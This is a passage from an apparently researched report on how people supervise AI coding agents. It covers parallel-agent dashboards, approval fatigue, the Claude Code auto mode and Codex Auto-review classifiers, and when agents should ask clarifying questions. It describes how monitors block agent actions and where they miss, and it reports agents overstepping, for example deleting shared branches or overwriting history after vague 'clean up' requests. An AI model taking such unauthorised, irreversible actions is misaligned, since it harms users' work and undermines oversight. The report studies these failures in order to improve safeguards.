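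If each agent can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, a developer can supervise at most five. A developer who doesn't trust the agents and checks each one after 10 minutes can manage only three. One who trusts them too much may come back to an agent after 40 minutes and find that it got stuck halfway. Entering 40 minutes in the old formula gives nine agents, but each would be idle for half of that time. A better agent therefore helps less than it could until the supervisor learns how long she can leave it alone, and she may have to learn this again for each new model and kind of task.

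People can also give commands to groups of robots. Three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that group commands are necessary for large teams but make it harder to observe and direct each robot.

### How developers run several agents

The fan-out studies mostly assume that robots work independently, but two coding agents may edit the same file. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 people at one research organization who regularly ran several coding sessions at once; half were doctoral interns. They estimated that parallel work made up 45% of their coding, almost as much as work with a single agent. Most ran two to four sessions, most commonly three. They usually started another session to fill the time spent waiting for the first.

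All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They coped in ways that Long and colleagues sort into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Planning meant dividing a large goal into tasks, choosing one to watch closely and giving each agent the files, constraints and success criteria it needed. To isolate the agents, 11 of the 14 divided the work so that no two agents would touch the same output, and some gave each agent its own copy of the code. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

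Developers kept logs because they forgot what they had asked the assistants to do. One developer focused on a single window and then could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given in another. Seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they could reread or load into the next session.

To observe the agents, ten people arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. Triaging meant deciding which session needed their attention immediately. They stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. They missed questions and errors most often, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting some time for an answer.

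### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, around the five practices. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which agent should do each task. A logger records and summarizes each session. A dashboard shows what every agent is doing and blinks when one needs attention.

Sixteen developers from the same company tried the tool. Each spent up to 20 minutes on one small project with it and up to 20 minutes on another with an ordinary coding assistant. The researchers varied the order and which project went with which tool. Each project had six tickets, or small programming tasks, some of which depended on each other or touched the same file.

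| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Constantly context-switching" (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

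With the tool, developers completed 63% more tickets per minute, ran about one more agent at once at their peak, and reported less context switching. The last two rows show no statistically significant change. The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a small improvement in control, but they reported large improvements in noticing what the agents were doing.

The gain in speed may be smaller in ordinary work. Participants did not have to review code, merge changes or return to a task the next day, and the researchers checked only whether the code implemented each ticket, not its quality. Almost all the participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and the tool came with a short video that taught the five practices. On the other hand, 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets with the tool, so the study could not measure how much more they might have done.

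The researchers tested the tool as a whole, so they could not separate the effect of the plan from that of the dashboard. The plan may have mattered more for output. In an exploratory analysis, developers whose coordination ratings improved most also gained most in tickets per minute. Those whose monitoring ratings improved most felt more efficient, but the researchers detected no link between that improvement and how much they completed.

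### Why seeing every agent does not make the work easier to judge

A dashboard shows whether an agent is running, stuck, waiting or finished. A supervisor also needs to know whether the approach is right and the result correct, because an agent can run smoothly on a mistaken assumption. In the billing case, a dashboard would have shown the refund agent as running and then as completed. It would not have flagged the 30-day limit, because the agent never raised a question about it. Long and colleagues asked the 16 developers whether the tool or the ordinary setup made output easier to verify. Nine saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose the ordinary setup.

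Agents produce text far faster than a supervisor can read it. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents generated 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. A person supervising three agents therefore has to rely on summaries for most of what the agents do.

Some developers also felt they understood the work less well with the tool. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched sessions, and two said this had reinforced their memory of the work. One developer described "giving up my internal representation" when the tool kept track, and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". A third tended to keep moving through the plan and was less likely to inspect the work or ask follow-up questions. Some of the effort the tool removed had apparently kept them familiar enough with the code to correct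 it.

Long and colleagues suggest that tools should let developers move quickly from a task's status to the code and decisions behind it. They also think the amount of detail should depend on the task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a corrected typo. ParallelPilot already has a button that opens the agent's session, but perceived control still didn't improve significantly. A link to the evidence saves the supervisor from searching for it, but she still needs time to read it, and with more agents running she has less time for each.

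### Mental fatigue

Supervising several agents may be tiring even for someone who has enough time for all of them. Osmani's *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026) describes the strain of keeping several problems in mind while worrying about mistakes an agent might be making unnoticed.

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. In a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. People described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog, with headaches and slower decisions.

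Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than others, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the rest.

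Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, ran the survey with a co-author from the University of California, Riverside. The figures are self-reported and show only correlation, although the firm writes in its summary that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit. People in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired for other reasons, and someone who already wants to leave may be quicker to blame the tools. Respondents had to name the cause of their fatigue as well as report it, and they were asked whether they had ever felt brain fry, so the 14% could include people who had felt it only once.

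The survey also counted tools rather than agents. A person can use four AI tools one after another or run four agents inside one, so the survey doesn't show how many agents a person can supervise before becoming exhausted. Workers whose managers gave them training and support with AI reported less brain fry, but better-run companies may have less tired staff for other reasons.

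## Approval prompts and the limits of human attention

A supervisor who runs several agents may get an approval prompt from any of them at any time. Each prompt lets her prevent a harmful action, but only if she reads the prompt and understands what the action would do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their coding agents a second model that can answer most of these prompts for her, partly because they doubted that people were reading them.

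### How a coding agent decides whether to run, ask or refuse

Coding agents rely on two kinds of control, sandboxes and permission settings. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach once it runs. For instance, the operating system might let the command change files only in the project folder and block its network access. Permission settings determine whether the command runs at all and whether a person has to agree first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex as having both a sandbox, which limits what it can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask.

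Claude Code takes every proposed action through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies settles the matter. Anthropic's documentation gives the sequence for auto mode, in which a second model stands in for the user:

1. Claude Code checks the rules that the user or her organization has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. She might let the agent run the project's tests freely and forbid it to delete folders.
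2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files, and edit those in the project folder, without asking. There are a few exceptions, such as edits to protected files.
3. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests, goes to the second model, the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way.

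In manual mode, the older default, the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This mode has no classifier at step 3.

In the billing case, an agent in auto mode could read the invoice code and write the refund function without any check, because both happen inside the project folder. It could run the tests if the developer had written a rule allowing them. If it tried to change the live customer database, the classifier should block it. By default, the classifier is set to block changes to production databases, mass deletion of stored data, commands that discard unsaved work, and merging a pull request that no human has approved.

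### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

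The hardest part of the classifier's task is determining what the user has authorized. In one incident Anthropic logged internally, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a code base. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic wants auto mode to block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. A user who wants a blocked action can approve it in the conversation, but they have to name what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. Their approval normally covers one action.

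Blocks can pile up if the agent keeps trying or the classifier keeps misjudging, so auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. In an unattended run, nobody can approve it, so the action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, unless the user had already chosen another default. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

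### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works inside its sandbox without asking, and requests approval to go further, for example to use the network or edit a file outside the project. With Auto-review on, a separate agent answers the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

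| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model checks | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's updates and tool calls, and what the tools returned |
| When it stops deciding | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
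| What happens then | Approval prompts return | The agent's turn ends |
| How users get it | On by default | Users switch it on |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own staff. Of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer a prompt for each of the other 720. Instead, a reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

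The sandbox therefore removed far more prompts than the reviewing agent did. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to widen the sandbox slightly, by adding a particular folder or test command, before relying on the reviewer to approve the same request repeatedly.

OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about the default. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese version of its help page, tells users to start most tasks in the mode that asks a person for approval. But Codex has also cut back on prompts. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an article for developers, an August 20 release removed a policy that made Codex ask before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox.

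### What people do with approval prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use AI agents in software work and a subsequent survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

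About three quarters of them also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Being selective is a sensible way to handle many prompts, as long as the prompts show which requests are risky.

Approval prompts often don't show users what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the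 prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

Some newer systems let an approver review an action's effects before they become permanent. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command in a sandbox, gives an automated approver a report of what changed, and restores the sandbox to its earlier state if the approver rejects the command. Another system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes in a staging area until a person has reviewed them. These methods work well for files, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

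People also avoid prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A system that prompts too often can therefore end up with less oversight than one that prompts rarely.

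### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment run through a research vendor. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

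Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands, so adding the testers to auto mode would have raised its catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

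### How much the evidence supports

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this. Suppose 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 5, along with 25 harmless actions she doesn't want, approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but will usually approve all 5 dangerous ones. When most requests are safe, even a good reviewer approves most of them. OpenAI's reviewing agent, for example, approved about 99% of the requests it received in ordinary work, but denied 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted.

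Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are not clicking "yes" to everything. But a plan contains far more choices that a person might dislike than a command to list some files does, so the rejection rates for plans and commands would differ even if people read both with equal care.

The experiment is better evidence, since every tester faced a command that deserved a refusal. Its main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose customer database is at risk might read more carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they take more care at work than on personal projects. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. A rate of 13.6% is so low that real developers could do several times better and still miss most dangerous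 commands, but the exact gap between people and the classifier is probably different in ordinary work.

People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

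Their prompts described each action in plain language. There were only 18, and more than a third were worth questioning. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among dozens of routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these three features mattered most, but each would make a reviewer's job easier.

Yan's study also shows that asking about the right actions isn't enough. A second group saw prompts only for actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven, but participants still approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action individually. (Yan added participants to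 the third group after random assignment had ended.) Not every approval was a mistake, though. In the group that decided on every action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have liked the idea.

False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked the testers' harmless commands, but its earlier engineering article reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

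When harmful actions are rare, even a 0.4% false-positive rate can make most blocks false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a classifier with these error rates would stop about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the agent finds another route, as it usually does, but the number of blocks is then a poor measure of safety. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

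Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen the mode themselves, which could distort the comparison because some people switch to manual review for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand whenever he works on production systems.

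Most of these figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and gain when those agents run longer without interruption. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

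The experiment provides strong evidence that people who click through dozens of routine prompts are a weak safeguard. It doesn't show that the classifier is a better safeguard than someone who reads every command carefully, and the engineering article acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how many actions an automated guard should send to a person who gets tired. The guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest. The chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action is

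r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far and C is their capacity, the number they can handle before they start to tire. Up to C the reviewer makes no mistakes. After that, each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there.

With a capacity of 25, reliability is 1 at the 25th review. At the 50th it is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5, and at the 65th it is 1 − 0.02 × 40, or 0.2. Turan ran 125 sample actions through this model with different cut-offs for the risk score:

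| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions to the human reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 80 actions (64%) lets through 42%. About 60 of the 125 actions arrive after the reviewer's reliability has fallen to its minimum, compared with about 15 of the 80. The guard lets some dangerous actions run unseen, but the reviewer no longer uses up attention on the actions that look least risky.

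Turan says that this is a simulation and that the result follows from assuming the reviewer tires. Nobody fitted the slope or the floor to real people. Two thirds of the sample actions needed approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so a company couldn't adopt 64% as a target.

Turan calls the model's assumption of a perfectly reliable fresh reviewer optimistic, and Anthropic's experiment conflicts with it. Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands, below the 20% reliability to which the model's reviewer eventually falls. Later they refused 5%, which is consistent with reliability falling as the number of prompts grows, but fatigue explains only part of the failure.

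If real reviewers' catch rate starts at 17%, keeping them fresh can at best raise it from 5% to 17%, and designers would gain more by making prompts easier to understand or adding an independent check. That estimate may be too pessimistic for a system that prompts users only a few times a day. Each prompt would be unusual, and many of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they look harder at requests they don't expect.

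### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users were already moving away from approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. In the company's autonomy study, they used full auto-approval in about twice the share of sessions that new users did, and they interrupted the assistant nearly twice as often.

When people switch from approving actions to interrupting, they seem to gain the chance to tell the agent something it didn't know. An approval prompt mainly lets them answer yes or no. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 5% they changed the requirements partway through.

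Interruption is also limited, because the supervisor has to notice the problem herself. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so an action may be over before she has read about it. A few turns run for more than 45 minutes, longer than most people will watch. She also can't watch three agents at once. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but nobody has measured how often they notice when they need to intervene.

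The autonomy figures also come from comparing users with different amounts of experience. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start, and those who had a bad experience may have left. The new default makes the pattern harder to study because beginners now start with the automatic approval that earlier users chose after months of practice. Beginners may learn to interrupt just as well, or they may never learn to recognize the agent's mistakes because they haven't spent those months reading its commands.

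### What an automated check cannot decide

The classifier compares an action with a list of harms and with what the user has said. It can stop a harmful command, but it cannot determine what the user wants when the user hasn't said. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had written "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

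How much risk to accept is also partly the supervisor's choice. Turan had a language model rate the 125 sample actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer rated 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real companies differ in the same way. Someone has to choose a standard before a classifier can apply it.

Some users keep decisions for themselves even when nothing dangerous is involved. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, so he can read each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. A polite, accurate email would pass any test for harm but could still include something the sender didn't mean to say.

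According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it. A person who turns on auto mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore not be asked some questions that only she could answer.

In the billing case, the classifier would not check the 30-day refund limit, because the agent writes it into a file in the project folder and such edits are exempt. The classifier would not block the limit anyway, since a 30-day limit is no more harmful to the computer than a 60-day one. Manual mode would show the developer the line, but only among dozens of other edits waiting for her approval.

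## When an assistant should stop and ask

An assistant asks a clarifying question when a request leaves something out or has several possible readings. By asking one, the agent in the billing case could have avoided the 30-day refund limit that nobody chose. But an agent that asked about every open detail would save the supervisor very little work.

### The ask-or-proceed rule

An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the time a wrong guess would cost and c the time a question would cost. The agent should ask when

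(1 − p) × L > c

In the billing case, one of the agent's questions was whether to change old invoices or issue separate credit notes. Suppose it finds credit notes elsewhere in the code and estimates a probability of 0.7 that the company wants them here too. If it guesses wrong, the developer will need 60 minutes to find and fix the mistake, so guessing takes 0.3 × 60, or 18 minutes, of her time on average. A question takes her 5 minutes, 3 to recall what the agent was doing and 2 to answer, so it is worth asking.

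If the agent also finds a written accounting policy that favors credit notes, the probability might rise to 0.95. Guessing would then waste only 3 minutes on average, so the agent should proceed and state its assumption where the developer will see it. The break-even probability is 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92.

The rule comes from research on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, illustrated it with LookOut, a Microsoft system that helped people schedule meetings. The program estimates the probability p that the user has a certain goal, such as arranging a meeting, and calculates the expected utility of acting:

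EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

The expected utility of not acting has the same form. If the program can also ask the user, it does nothing when p is below a lower threshold, acts when p is above a higher one, and asks when p is between them. An agent with a delegated task usually has to choose between readings of its instructions rather than whether to act. With two readings and the numbers above, it should choose credit notes if the probability that the user meant them is above 0.92, choose changed invoices if that probability is below 0.08, and ask in between.

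*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best expected result after the answer minus the best expected result without it. By this measure, the credit-note question is worth 18 minutes, before subtracting the time lost by asking. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle it.

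### What changes the answer

The same rule can give different answers as the circumstances of the billing case change.

| Situation | p | Cost of a wrong guess | Cost of asking | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence for credit notes | 0.7 | 60 min | 5 min | 18 min | Ask |
| A written policy | 0.95 | 60 min | 5 min | 3 min | Proceed |
| The agent will also email customers | 0.95 | 600 min | 5 min | 30 min | Ask |
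| Review may miss the mistake | 0.95 | 168 min | 5 min | 8.4 min | Ask |
| The supervisor is busy | 0.8 | 60 min | 15 min | 12 min | Proceed |

In the third row, the agent will email the new documents to customers as soon as it makes them. It can't recall those emails, and staff might need ten hours to apologize and correct the accounts. A five-minute question is worthwhile even if the chance of that is only 5%.

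The fourth row accounts for mistakes discovered late. Suppose the developer catches four out of five wrong guesses at review and loses 60 minutes on each, but the fifth goes unnoticed for months and loses them 600 minutes. The average loss per wrong guess is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600, or 168 minutes. An agent that counts only the mistakes people catch quickly will therefore ask too rarely.

In the last row, the developer is in the middle of other work and needs 10 more minutes to get back into it after answering. The question would be worth asking if it took 5 minutes, but it isn't worth 15. At a probability of 0.7, guessing would waste 18 minutes, so the agent should interrupt her.

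An agent has to estimate all these numbers, and the probability that its guess is right is likely the hardest. If it puts that probability at 95% when the true figure is 70%, it skips a question that would have saved 13 minutes on average. The calculation also covers only whether the guess is right. The product's owner may want to decide the refund period personally even if the agent could predict the answer, and minutes are a poor measure of that preference.

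### Gaps that agents don't notice

The rule can't help an agent that doesn't recognize that there is a choice. Researchers test for this by taking a task with complete instructions, hiding part of them and checking the result against the original. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 computer tasks. They made the goal, the context or the constraints of each task either ambiguous or missing, which gave six incomplete versions plus the full one. In one task, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the programs that run a model and its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

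A run succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all its constraints. These are the averages, in percent:

| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | n/a |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
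| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The last column is an estimate because nobody replied to the agents' questions. When an agent asked for clarification, the researchers substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that one reply would restore all the missing information, so the estimate is probably too generous.

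The zero in the bottom row is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told. But the agents could have asked what they were allowed to do. The gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of those runs, compared with roughly a third when the goal was missing. Nothing prompts an agent to stop when a constraint is missing, because it can still finish the job, whereas it can't get far without a goal. The refund limit is one such constraint, because the function works just as well with the wrong number.

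How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the program that runs the model, than on the model itself. With the NullClaw harness, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A company that switches harnesses may therefore get a different number of questions even if it keeps the same model.

### Missing details in research reports

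A wrong guess may go unnoticed in a written report, whereas in code a failed test can reveal it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search for documents in many steps and write a long answer with citations. They first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers and compared the first version of each query with the last. Among 176 pairs where the researcher had added information, 45% of the first versions lacked the scope, such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Some queries lacked more than one of these.

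Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the questions in three standard tests, gave the questions to three agents, and recorded whether each agent asked the user, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing the omission. With all the details removed from one set of academic questions, GPT-5.4 asked in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6%, and showed no sign of noticing in 74.3%. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in about 1% of runs or fewer and showed no sign of noticing in 87.2% and 92.8%, respectively.

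The answers scored between 26% and 65% lower against the original questions, depending on the agent and the test, but their citations supported the text about as well as before. One question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the reference to the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell by half. A reader who checked only the sources would have found little wrong with either answer. The manager in the briefing case faces a similar problem if the assistant considers only costs. She may discover the gap after reading the whole document, and then she has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the request and wait for a new document.

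Stating an assumption did not reliably protect quality. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. If so, the comparison suggests that agents often proceeded when they should have asked, but it doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The main benefit of stating an assumption is that the reader can quickly spot a wrong one, and the scores don't measure this. If the briefing opened with "I considered only costs," the manager could send it back before reading further.

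### How much the answers help

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of asking by giving agents a simulated user to question. The simulated user was a language model that had the original instructions and answered questions about the parts the researchers had deleted. For anything else, it told the agent to use its best judgment. The researchers made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing tests. They ran agents on each one and sorted the versions by whether agents always failed without the missing information, sometimes succeeded, or reliably worked it out.

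Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of a set of 100 tasks requiring various tools when it had complete instructions. With incomplete instructions, it solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt and rose from 42% to 74%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its attempts and rose from 44% to 65%. The gains from asking are better evidence than the low scores without questions, which partly reflect the researchers' decision to make half of the set from versions that agents had always failed. These models date from late 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

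Asking helped less in a set of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% when it couldn't ask questions and did no better when it could, though it asked in 11% of attempts. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. A coding agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code, but these results suggest that Sonnet also left some useful questions unasked.

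Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user's availability. For one group of tasks, its instructions described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help. For another, they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, Sonnet asked 266 questions with the first description and 124 with the second. With the executive, it still kept about two thirds of the improvement in partial scores. A supervisor can therefore reduce interruptions by telling the agent how busy she is, though some tasks will turn out worse.

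The researchers also had a language model judge the questions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. Among attempts where the model asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Vague instructions could also be more harmful than missing ones. An agent told to use "the file" would often pick one confidently, while an agent that had no file at all was more likely to notice that something was missing. In AM-BENCH, agents did worse with missing goals than with ambiguous ones when nobody answered their questions. With answers, they were estimated to do worse with ambiguous goals, apparently because they were more likely to notice when a goal was missing.

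### Why more questions can stop helping

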